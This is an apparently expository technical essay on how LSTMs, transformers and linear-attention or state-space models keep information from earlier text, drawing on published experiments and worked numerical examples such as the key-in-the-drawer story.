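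A forget gate must stay very close to 1 to carry a value across hundreds of tokens. A gate of 0.99 leaves under 2% of the value after 400 tokens, while 0.999 leaves 67%. The gate's starting value matters too. With small random weights and no bias, a sigmoid gate starts at about 0.5, which leaves only about 0.1% after ten steps. In *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, Tallec and Ollivier (2017) set the forget gates' bias to 2 before training, which starts them at about 0.88 and leaves 28% after ten steps.

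### The 1997 tests

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on artificial sequences in which they controlled the length of the gap. In the simplest long-gap test, the network had to predict the last symbol of one of two sequences. The sequences differed only in their first and last symbols, and each ended with the symbol it began with. They also tested an older method, real-time recurrent learning, which computes the same gradient as backpropagation through time but moves forward through the sequence. It succeeded in at most 78% of 18 trials with a gap of 4 steps and never succeeded with a gap of 10. With a gap of 100, backpropagation through time never succeeded either, while the LSTM always did.

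| Task | Shortest gap in steps | Training sequences the LSTM needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first symbol at the end | 100 | 5,040 |
| The same, among random distractor symbols | 1,001 | 49,000 |
| Report the order of two marked symbols | 30 | 31,390 |
| Add two marked numbers | 500 | 853,000 |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 1,273,000 |

In the adding task, each step supplies a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. At the end, the network has to give the sum of the two marked numbers, so it has to hold precise values and not just a yes or no. An LSTM with 93 weights got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong at the longest gap.

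Some established tests of the time were much easier than they looked. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that choosing weights at random until a network worked solved several of them faster than any published training method. They therefore favoured tasks that need many weights or precise values, where guessing is impractical. In their long-gap tests, every training sequence had a long gap, so the network couldn't learn the rule on short gaps and then extend it to longer ones.

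These results show that an LSTM can learn to carry a symbol or a number across a thousand steps in artificial tasks where the loss depends entirely on that item. In ordinary text, a distant fact affects the prediction of only a few tokens, so an LSTM trained on text may not keep it for that long.

### The gates have to be learned too

A forget gate near 1 keeps the gradient alive only after the network has learned to produce one. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the usual account of the LSTM skips this step. The learning signal for a forget gate is

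∂L/∂f(t) = ∂L/∂c(t) ⊙ c(t−1)

For a gate early in the text, the gradient ∂L/∂c(t) passes back through all the later steps, and it vanishes on the way if the later gates are still poorly trained. The formula also implies that a forget gate gets no gradient while the cell is empty, since c(t−1) is then zero.

Fan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sequences whose first and last tokens determined the answer, with irrelevant tokens between them. The network had to report which of two groups the tokens came from and whether they were the same token. The last token alone reveals the group, so a network with no memory can score 50%. LSTMs with ten hidden units learned the task on short sequences but fell to about 50% on long ones. Placing both informative tokens within the last ten positions in 20% of the training sequences raised accuracy on the long-gap test sequences to about 90% or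 higher. A simple recurrent network stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 units and the same change to its training data.

The LSTMs in the 1997 results succeeded without any short examples, but the 2026 task fits an exception that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had identified. When the answer depends on whether two distant inputs match, storing only one of them doesn't improve the answer, so training has no partial success to build on. In the adding task, by contrast, storing one of the two numbers brings the network's answer closer to the correct sum.

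When Fan and colleagues supplied short examples for only one group of tokens, accuracy also rose on the other group, though by less. The networks had apparently learned something general about keeping a token and ignoring what follows. Ordinary text probably helps in a similar way, because a story that mentions a key is much more likely to refer to it again in the next sentence than several hundred words later.

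Long memory also causes a problem unrelated to vanishing gradients. Livi cites work showing that the longer a network remembers, the more its output changes when its weights change slightly. For example, a unit that computes h(t) = λh(t−1) + 1 settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999, so increasing the weight by 0.009 makes the output ten times larger. Such a network is hard to train by small steps even if its gradients never explode.

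### Truncated training

Backpropagation through time has to store every state it will go back through. On a whole book, the memory needed would grow with the book's length, and the network would update its weights only once per complete reading. Truncated backpropagation through time instead splits the text into segments of, for example, 50 tokens. The network reads a segment, computes the gradient within it, updates its weights, and starts the next segment from the state it had reached. Training treats that starting state as a fixed input, so information passes forward across the cut between segments but gradients don't flow back. The sum for ∂L(t)/∂W therefore loses every term whose step k lies before the cut.

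(The 1997 LSTM also cut gradients, but in a different place. Its training discarded any learning signal that left a memory cell and let signals inside a cell run back as far as they could.)

Suppose that the question about the key comes 300 tokens after the drawer sentence, and the segments are 50 tokens long. The state that enters the last segment may contain the drawer. If it does, the error at the answer can teach the network to read the location from the state, but not to store it there, because the storing happened in an earlier segment. The network has to learn to store locations from other passages, where a location is stored and used within the same segment. Because the weights are the same at every step, a network that learns to store locations over 20 tokens also stores them over 300, and a cell entry with a forget gate near 1 keeps its value across segment boundaries.

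Truncated backpropagation fails for information that is useful only at long range. By an old British convention, a letter that opens with "Dear Sir" closes with "Yours faithfully", and one that opens with "Dear Mr Smith" closes with "Yours sincerely". If every letter in the training text is longer than a segment, the error at a closing never propagates back to the opening. The network may still get some closings right, because its state may retain the greeting for another reason, such as predicting the tone of the letter, but it gets no training signal to retain the greeting for the closing.

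Leaving out the distant terms can also make the gradient point the wrong way. Tallec and Ollivier built a system in which one adjustable parameter raises the output at first but lowers it by more later. An influence can cross the whole system in 23 steps, but training diverged with segments of 10 and 100 steps and converged only with 200. At the start of every segment, the gradient includes the early rise but omits the larger fall that follows. Reducing the learning rate doesn't help, because the updates still go in the wrong direction.

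One remedy is to cut backpropagation at random points. If the chance of a cut after a given step is c, the method multiplies each learning signal that gets through by 1/(1 − c), which makes the gradient correct on average. It converged in all five runs on the artificial problem. On English text, with segments averaging 50 characters (fewer than ten words), it lowered an LSTM's test error only from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character. This small gain doesn't show that distant text hardly matters, because the error, like perplexity, is an average and can hide larger gains on a few characters.

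Guarantees for truncated training all need a condition on how gradients behave. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) proves that the error in the gradient shrinks geometrically with segment length if gradients decay quickly beyond the network's memory. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, add that a segment lacks context at both ends. States near its start lack the past, if the network doesn't carry its state over, and states near its end lack the later losses they would have affected. Under exponential decay, both errors shrink exponentially with distance from the cuts, so they propose updating the weights only from the middle of each segment. These guarantees are useful for a network with a short memory, but their assumptions exclude one that should keep the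 key's location for 300 tokens, because gradients that decay within a segment couldn't teach it to do so.

The technique is still in use. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) describes code for state-space models, which are recurrent models whose update is linear in the state. The code can process a long text in segments and either let gradients flow back across the boundaries between segments or cut them there. Training memory grows with the length of the text unless the gradients are cut. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models that read a long text in segments, and lets gradients flow back across a fixed number of boundaries.

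### Never stored, overwritten, or never learned

When a recurrent network gets the question about the key wrong, the persistence condition has often failed. It can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. Comparing the network's states on the original story and the coat-pocket version helps to separate these reasons.

If the two states do not encode different locations just after the brother has put the key away, the network never stored the location. In an LSTM, the input gate stayed near 0 at "drawer" or "pocket", or the candidate value was the same for both words. If the states differ at that point but not at the question, later tokens have overwritten the location, or a forget gate slightly below 1 has let it fade. Overwriting is sometimes correct, as when the drawer replaces the blue box, and sometimes unavoidable, because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited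 amount of information.

Storage that was never learned is a failure of training: some setting of the weights would have kept the location, but gradient descent didn't find it. This failure lies behind many cases of the other two. Comparing states on one story can't reveal it, because an input gate that never learned to open looks the same as one that should stay shut. The test is to change the training and keep the network the same size. Fan and colleagues' LSTMs had ten units both when they failed and when they succeeded, so lack of room can't explain the failure, and the right remedy was short examples rather than a larger state.

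A vanishing gradient does not show that a network has lost information. The tanh unit with w = 2 has almost no gradient after 20 steps, but it still holds its stored bit.

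## What trained recurrent networks kept from earlier text

From 2015 onwards, several groups trained recurrent networks on ordinary text and tested what their states retained, which artificial memory tasks do not show. Some altered the text that a network read, and others recorded or altered the activity of its cells. Nearly all of this work concerns networks from before 2019, most of them very small by current standards.

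### Cutting, shuffling and deleting earlier text

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained a standard three-layer LSTM on either 0.9 million tokens of Wall Street Journal articles or 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then removed information from the text before each word the network had to predict and measured how much its loss rose. If it rose, the network had presumably been using that information.

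Khandelwal et al. (2018) gave a trained recurrent network only the last n tokens of text. Its perplexity came within about 1% of the full-history value once n reached 150 on news and 250 on Wikipedia, so they estimated its effective context size at about 200 tokens. Changing the network's size or the length of its training segments changed its perplexity but barely changed its effective context size. The default training segments were about 70 tokens long, so the network was using text from further back than gradients had reached during training.

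The figure of 200 averages over very different words. The network used only about the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the". It used about 50 to predict words that occurred at least 800 times in the training data, and more than 200 to predict rarer words.

The next tests kept 300 tokens of context and changed their order. Shuffling or reversing a 20-token stretch raised the loss a great deal if the stretch lay within the last 20 tokens, and far less if it lay further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing those tokens with random text still raised the loss. The network was therefore using which distant words had occurred, but not their order.

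Suppose the brother moves the key from the box to the drawer in one version of the key story, and from the drawer to the box in another. Both versions contain exactly the same words. If a network's predictions don't depend on the order of words more than 50 tokens back, it can't favour the right answer in both versions when the move is that far back. An average over all tokens could still hide a few words whose prediction did depend on distant order.

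Trained recurrent networks relied most on the content words in earlier text (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Deleting all content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65% on news text, while deleting the same number of tokens at random raised it by 17%. More than 20 tokens back, only content words had a sizeable effect.

Khandelwal and colleagues then asked whether the network, when it predicted a word that had already appeared, had kept that particular word or guessed it from the general subject. They deleted either the earlier occurrences of the word or all text more than 50 tokens back. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity on news text. Its last column gives the gap between the plain LSTM and the same LSTM with an added cache.

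| Where the word had appeared | Delete its earlier occurrences | Delete all text beyond 50 tokens | Do without the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 tokens | 9% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Only further back | 2% | 12% | 28% |

When a word had appeared only in the distant text, deleting it barely affected the network's prediction of that word, but deleting the text around it made the prediction worse. The network copied words only from nearby text, and apparently predicted words from the distant text using a rough representation of the topic.

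The cache stores the hidden state from each earlier prediction together with the word that followed. For each new prediction, it compares the current hidden state with the stored ones and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. On Wikipedia, the gap between the network with and without the cache was 53% for words that had appeared only in distant text. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not appeared before, which made up about 36% of words in the news text and 20% in Wikipedia.

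### Training on damaged text

The network was not trained on shuffled or truncated text, so these changes could raise its loss because they were unfamiliar, as well as because they removed information. For this reason, Khandelwal and colleagues describe all their measured losses as upper bounds, which would probably be lower if the network had also trained on altered text. A network trained for short contexts might therefore need far fewer than 200 tokens to do almost as well.

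The results that showed almost no effect are safer to interpret. Shuffling distant words barely raised the loss, even though the network had never trained on shuffled text, so this network was making very little use of their order.

In *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017) trained an LSTM on Wall Street Journal text that could see only about a dozen preceding words. Its perplexity was 91, about 8% higher than the 84 of an LSTM with unlimited history. Khandelwal and colleagues' network did 25% worse when they cut its context to 13 tokens at test time. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training. Their network was also much better before the cut, with a perplexity of 57 on the news test set, which may be why its performance fell more.

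*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) used a cleaner method, training a new model for each kind of change to the context. The models were transformers, so the results show what a model can extract from distant text but are weak evidence of what an LSTM's state holds. The paper measured how much of the benefit of 512 extra tokens of context remained after each change. For predictions made at least 256 tokens after the altered stretch, shuffling all its words removed 84% of the benefit, while shuffling the order of its sentences removed only 14%. Deleting every word except the nouns improved the predictions.

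Distant word order is therefore of some use, at least within a sentence, and the LSTM was probably insensitive to it because of the network itself or its small training set. However, extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens in these experiments lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

Damaging the text shows what information a network uses, but not how the network stores it. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, 2015) trained LSTMs to predict one character at a time, on either *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code, and tracked individual memory cells as the networks read.

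Among the LSTM cells that Karpathy and colleagues examined, one started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character, which helps a network predict where the line will break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or code comments, and one grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first developed on shorter quotations and then worked on longer ones. One would expect this because an LSTM applies the same weights at every character.

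These cells are selected examples, and the study didn't alter them to check that the network relied on them. A separate test on the whole network gives better evidence that it used earlier text. In the Linux code, a closing brace can come hundreds of characters after its opening brace. Karpathy and colleagues compared the probabilities that the LSTM gave to closing braces with those from a model limited to the last 20 characters. When the opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, so the network was using opening braces beyond the other model's range, but less reliably at longer distances.

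### Singular and plural

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to match "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. To get the verb right, a network must store whether the subject is singular or plural and keep the closer noun from overwriting it.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million cases of subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia. They trained a 50-unit LSTM specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong 0.83% of the time. This low error rate partly reflects how easy most sentences are, since a network that saw only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Still, the LSTM was wrong in only 17.6% of cases where four nouns that differed in number from the subject came between it and the verb.

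LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A small one got 6.78% of sentences wrong overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with more than 300 times as many units was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single misleading noun. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach this kind of grammar.

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, found that it could be. They trained LSTMs only on next-word prediction, using Wikipedia text in four languages, and tested various kinds of agreement in real sentences. They also made nonsense versions by replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form, so that a network couldn't succeed by relying on facts such as that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't.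 The table gives the percentage of cases in which the LSTM gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

| Language | Real sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense sentences, LSTM limited to five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% |

Italian speakers got 94.5% of the real Italian sentences right and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, only slightly better than the network. On Linzen and colleagues' sentences, the new English model came close to the specially trained LSTM. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning for the improvement but do not establish which change mattered.

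In this test, only 3.6 to 4.5 words on average separated the two words that had to agree, depending on the language. In Hebrew and Russian, an LSTM limited to five tokens scored only about three points below the full LSTM on nonsense sentences. The results are good evidence that the networks learned grammatical structure, but weaker evidence that they carried it over long distances.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for where Gulordava and colleagues' English network stored whether the subject was singular or plural. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested the network on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Zeroing one unit lowered accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing another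 lowered accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%. No other unit had a comparable effect.

The gates of these two units worked much as LSTM gates are designed to. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed, which kept the later noun out, and the forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb. A third unit, active from the subject to the verb, had strong connections that pushed the forget gates open and the input gates shut. The network had therefore learned to store the number and to recognise how long to keep it.

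Ten other units also encoded number, but only that of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units usually still held the right number. They suspect that the other ten interfered, which would mean the network kept the information but failed to use it.

With so few units storing grammatical number, the network might be unable to hold two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found similar units in Italian LSTMs, and 19 of 20 networks showed the same pattern of storage. They also tested an Italian network on sentences like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", which require it to keep the numbers of "boy" and "farmer" at the same time. The network handled the outer pair, "boy"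 and "knows", but did worse than chance on the inner pair, "farmer" and "watches". People also found the inner pair harder, but they stayed above chance.

A shortage of storage could explain this failure, but the failure doesn't prove one. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues ran English versions of the test on four sizes of GPT-2. These transformers were almost perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb. With three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", all four did worse than chance on sentences with a singular inner subject between two plural nouns. GPT-2 keeps an entry for every earlier word, so it can't have failed for lack of storage.

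### A unit that tracks sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they gave it film reviews, the value of one unit in its final state separated the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones. A cut-off on that value classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

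The unit also influenced what the network wrote. Holding it at +1 during text generation produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced mostly negative ones, though some contained a favourable sentence.

The 92.30% was only slightly above the 91.87% that an earlier classifier based on counting short phrases had reached on the same reviews, so the overall tone of a review is fairly easy to detect. The network did less well against phrase counting on longer documents. On Yelp reviews, a classifier trained on its full state scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a phrase-counting method. The researchers think this is because a network that reads individual characters concentrates on the last few sentences. The unit seems to have followed the current tone of the text, with later sentences partly replacing the effect of earlier ones.

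Transformers can also store sentiment this compactly. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in the internal activity of a small GPT-2 that represents sentiment.

### Why names were harder to keep than tone

Whether the text is inside a quotation, whether a subject is singular or plural, and the tone of a review all have few possible values, and each affects the next few words or characters as well as distant ones. A network can therefore learn to store them from short stretches of text, and storing them takes up little of its state. A person's name or the place where someone left a key can have thousands of possible values and may matter only once, hundreds of tokens later. This difference probably explains much of the pattern, although none of these studies tested it directly.

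In *Long-Short Range Context Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, Oualil, Singh and colleagues (2017) compared each hidden state with the states that followed it, up to 3,000 words later. The similarity disappeared quickly in a simple recurrent network but lasted over much longer distances in an LSTM. A slowly changing state is well suited to a topic or a tone, which can last for pages. However, similarity between two states doesn't show that either still contains a particular word.

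Karpathy and colleagues found that their LSTM had not learned to use a name it had just read to predict the same name again. In sentences such as "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him," if it failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it almost always failed on the same letters of the second, two words later, though the first occurrence should have made the second much easier to predict.

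*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* estimated how many errors came from failing to use earlier text. It counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. The best network made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters of *War and Peace*. Forgiving errors in words that had already appeared in the recent text removed 6% of the total. Making the network 26 times larger removed about 44,000 errors, but a model with access to at most the last nine characters could have avoided roughly 36,000 of those, so the extra size mostly improved short-range prediction.

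Recurrent networks of this generation could continue a text in the right subject, tone and grammatical form, and close a quotation opened much earlier. They were poor at reproducing a specific earlier item or using the order of distant events. Some models of 2026 that combine attention with a recurrent state still have similar strengths and weaknesses. Karpathy and colleagues proposed letting the model attend to the recent text as it made each prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a cache that worked in much the same way, and it helped the LSTM most with words that had appeared only far back in the text.

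## How attention keeps earlier text available

Khandelwal and colleagues' cache helped an LSTM because it could look up particular words from far back, whether or not the hidden state had kept them. Attention builds this kind of lookup into the network. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention so that a recurrent network no longer had to compress a whole sequence into one fixed-size list of numbers. The transformer uses attention without recurrence.

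### How a question finds the right sentence

In each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, x. It multiplies x by three learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To process the token at position t, it compares that token's query vector with the key vectors of all tokens up to t, then mixes their value vectors:

score(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

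weight(t, j) = exp(score(t, j)) / Σ exp(score(t, i)), summing over all i ≤ t

output(t) = Σ weight(t, j) v(j), summing over all j ≤ t

The dot product q · k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The second line is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The number d is the length of a key vector. If the entries were independent random numbers with a variance of 1, the dot product would have a typical size of √d, so dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one token. The usual way to write the formula covers every position at once, with one row per token in the matrices Q, K and V:

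Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A language model also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. The softmax turns that into a weight of 0, so the computation at each position can't use text that comes after it.

Suppose the story about the door key ends with "The key is in the", and the model has to predict the next word. The final "the" produces a query vector. If d is 64, and the query's dot product is 96 with the key vector of "drawer", 80 with that of "box", and 0 with those of 800 other tokens, dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 12, 10 and 0. After the softmax, "drawer" has 88% of the weight, "box" has 12%, and the other 800 tokens share 0.4%. The model adds the output, which is mostly the value vector of "drawer", to its representation of the final "the". If later layers preserve this information, "drawer" becomes the most probable next word.

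The numbers are invented, but a trained model has to produce a similar difference between "drawer" and "box", and it needs more than one layer to do so. In the first layer, the key vector of "drawer" depends only on the word and its position. Attention in that layer can add information from "moved" and "key" in the same sentence, so in the second layer the key vector of "drawer" can mark it as the place where the door key went. Each layer also runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

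The attention formula does not include distance. Swapping two stored tokens, along with their key and value vectors, would leave the output unchanged, so a transformer needs another source of information about word order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's representation before the first layer. The amount of text does affect attention, because every token receives some of the weight. In the example, increasing the number of irrelevant tokens from 800 to 100,000 reduces the share of "drawer" from 88% to 57%.

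### A short path for the learning signal

In a recurrent network, the learning signal from the answer to the drawer sentence shrinks or grows by one factor for every token in between. In attention, the effect of a small change in an earlier value vector on the output is just its weight:

∂output(t)/∂v(j) = weight(t, j)

The error at the answer is therefore multiplied by 0.88 when it reaches the value vector of "drawer", whether the gap is 6 tokens or 600. In an LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.99, 0.2% of the signal remains after 600 tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, compares the two by path length. Attention connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, while the number of steps in a recurrent layer grows with the length of the text.

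The signal still has to pass down through the layers, but there are usually dozens of them rather than thousands. Each layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so the signal has a direct path with a factor of 1, much like in an LSTM cell whose forget gate stays open.

An attention weight can be small before the model has learned which tokens to attend to. If all scores are equal, each of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 0.001. The resulting signal is weak, but it shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially. The problem is worse when the softmax has already put nearly all its weight on the wrong token, because the right token then gets almost no signal.

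Attention also helps recurrent networks. In *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020) prove lower bounds on the gradients of recurrent networks that attend to their own past states, which shows that attention reduces the vanishing-gradient problem. Storing all those states takes memory, so they propose a screening step that keeps only the relevant ones.

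Transformers may have replaced LSTMs more because of their speed than because of the shorter path. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, attributes most or perhaps all of their advantage to speed. In training, the whole text is available, so a transformer can process all its tokens at once, one layer after another. A recurrent network like the LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next.

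### The cache as a growing state

When a transformer generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of every token in each layer and appends a new pair for each new token:

K(t) = K(t−1) with k(t) added as a new row

V(t) = V(t−1) with v(t) added as a new row

This has the same form as a recurrent update, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where h is the two tables. Oren and colleagues therefore argue that a transformer is a recurrent network whose state has no fixed limit.

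Pakniyat (2026) describes language models in terms of control theory and proves that the cache is a complete state, meaning that the cache and the new token together determine the next prediction exactly. The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's representation depends only on the token and its position, so adding a token at the end leaves the earlier representations unchanged. If they are unchanged in one layer, they are also unchanged in the next, because attention gives later tokens a weight of 0. The stored vectors are therefore exactly those the model would compute by processing the whole text again.

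The proof assumes that the text fits in the context window. Pakniyat shows that the model becomes a Markov process over the window's contents if it drops its oldest tokens when the window is full. For the smallest GPT-2, those contents are the last 1,024 tokens.

Oren and colleagues then made the state finite by capping the number of rows. Their method, TOVA, needs no extra training. Once the cache is full, each layer discards the row that currently gets the least attention weight, averaged over its heads. They tested it on transformers with about 7 billion parameters and a full cache of 4,096 tokens. With 512 rows, an eighth of the full cache, perplexity on whole books stayed within 0.4 points of the full model's. When the task was to write a summary that answered a question about a story, TOVA needed between an eighth and a quarter of the cache to come within one point of the full model's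 score.

Questions about details in scientific papers needed half of the full state. Such questions depend on a few specific sentences, which TOVA can discard if no token attends to them before they are needed. Oren and colleagues say that capping the state brings back the difficulty that recurrent networks have with retrieving distant information. The small rise in perplexity is only weak evidence that the discarded entries were useless, because a few badly predicted tokens barely change perplexity. When GPT-4 judged stories, it preferred the full model's story to that of a model limited to 256 entries in 47% of cases, and to that of a model limited to 1,024 entries in 6%.

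Only 73–76% of the entries TOVA kept came from the recent text. It kept the first token of the text throughout, and it kept punctuation, possessive endings and plural proper nouns much longer than average.

### What the cache costs

Consider a transformer with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number:

32 × (1,024 + 1,024) × 2 = 131,072 bytes

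That is about 131 KB per token, or 131 GB for a million tokens, on top of the memory for the weights. An English token is about four characters long, so the cache takes up roughly 30,000 times as much space as the text. The LLaMA-2 model that Oren and colleagues measured stored four times as much per token, about 2.2 GB for its 4,096 tokens.

Rae and Razavi compared the state sizes of language models from before 2020. The LSTMs' states were typically between 4 KB and 64 KB and never more than 1 MB, so the entry for a single token in the 32-layer example is larger than a typical LSTM's whole state. The transformer in the comparison was Transformer-XL, a 2019 model that reads text in windows and keeps the activations (the lists x in each layer) of earlier windows so that attention can use them. Training treats these stored activations as fixed inputs, as truncated backpropagation treats the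 state at the start of a segment, so gradients don't cross from one window to an earlier one.

| Model | What it keeps | Size |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM for Wikipedia articles | fixed-size state | 4 KB |
| LSTM for news | fixed-size state | 64 KB |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | activations of 1,600 tokens | 112 MB |
| Transformer-XL, 24 layers | activations of 3,800 characters | 356 MB |
| 32-layer example above | key-value cache of a million tokens | 131 GB |
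| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | global cache of a million tokens | 0.89 GB |

Rae and Razavi suspected that much of this memory was unnecessary. They kept the long memory in only some layers of Transformer-XL and gave the others a memory of 128 tokens. On Wikipedia text, the 18-layer model had a perplexity of 18.3 with a long memory in every layer and 18.4 with one in only three evenly spaced layers. Perplexity rose to 20.1 when the three long memories were in the first three layers. They think a network has to build up a representation from nearby text before searching distant text is useful. For example, it has to combine characters into a name before it can look for an earlier mention of that name.

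The last row of the table comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), which reports that the model stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek's previous Flash model and 1/437 of that for its first model. To save space, the model merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, shares stored entries between layers, and stores most of the numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. Each layer attends to only a few hundred of the best-matching entries. Generating a token with a million tokens of context takes only about a quarter more computation than with 4,000.

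The global cache, which spans the whole text, grows by 890 bytes with every token, and after about 70 tokens it is larger than the 64 KB state of the LSTM for news. A second cache holds more detailed entries for the most recent tokens, but it stops growing once its window is full.

### A matrix in place of the cache

The softmax needs the score of every stored key vector before it can assign any weights, and that is why the cache has to keep each one. Without the softmax, the dot product itself can serve as the weight:

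output(t) = Σ v(j) (k(j) · q(t)) = [ Σ v(j) k(j)ᵀ ] q(t)

The query vector is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum. What remains in the brackets is a matrix, S, which the model can update one token at a time:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

output(t) = S(t) q(t)

The product v kᵀ of a token's value and key vectors is a table of every entry of v times every entry of k, and S is the running sum of these tables. With 64 entries in each vector, S has 4,096 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. This is linear attention, which is derived from attention but behaves as a recurrent network. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in a form that also kept the weights positive and made them add up to 1.

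When the matrix adds a new value to an old one, it can lose both. Suppose the key vector is (1, 0) for the door key and (0, 1) for the umbrella, and the value is 1 for the blue box and −1 for the drawer. The umbrella goes into the box, then the door key does, and then the brother moves the door key to the drawer. Adding the door key's new value to its old one gives 1 + (−1) = 0, which stands for neither place. The LSTM without a forget gate had the same problem.

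One remedy is to shrink the whole matrix by a factor γ before each addition:

S(t) = γ S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The newest location now outweighs the old one, but the umbrella fades too, although nobody has moved it. The delta rule is more selective. It first reads what the matrix currently holds under the new key vector and then adds only the difference:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β [v(t) − S(t−1) k(t)] k(t)ᵀ

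If the key vector has length 1 and β is 1, the updated matrix returns exactly v(t) for that key vector. Values stored under key vectors orthogonal to it do not change.

| Update rule | Result for the door key (right answer −1) | Result for the umbrella (right answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0 | 1 |
| Halve the matrix before each addition | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Delta rule with β = 1 | −1 | 1 |

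The delta rule works perfectly here because the two key vectors are at right angles. If their dot product were 0.6, the door key would still come out as −1 but the umbrella would come out as 0.04, so overwriting the door key's location would nearly erase the umbrella's. Both approaches keep the state at a fixed size, but TOVA loses some tokens completely and keeps the rest intact, while a matrix keeps a trace of everything and the traces can interfere with each other.

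Newer models let the network adjust these updates. RetNet, from 2023, uses fixed decay rates. Gated Delta Networks, from 2025, combine the delta rule with a decay that the network computes afresh for each token. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, list these beside Mamba and other state-space models, since all of them revise a compact state with a learned rule. A state-space model keeps a list h instead of a matrix:

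h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

In Mamba, A(t) multiplies each entry of h by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token, so it acts much like a forget gate. An LSTM's gates, however, also depend on its previous hidden state, which forces it to work through the text in order. In Mamba, they don't, and two updates combine into a single one of the same form:

h(2) = A(2)A(1) h(0) + [A(2)B(1) x(1) + B(2) x(2)]

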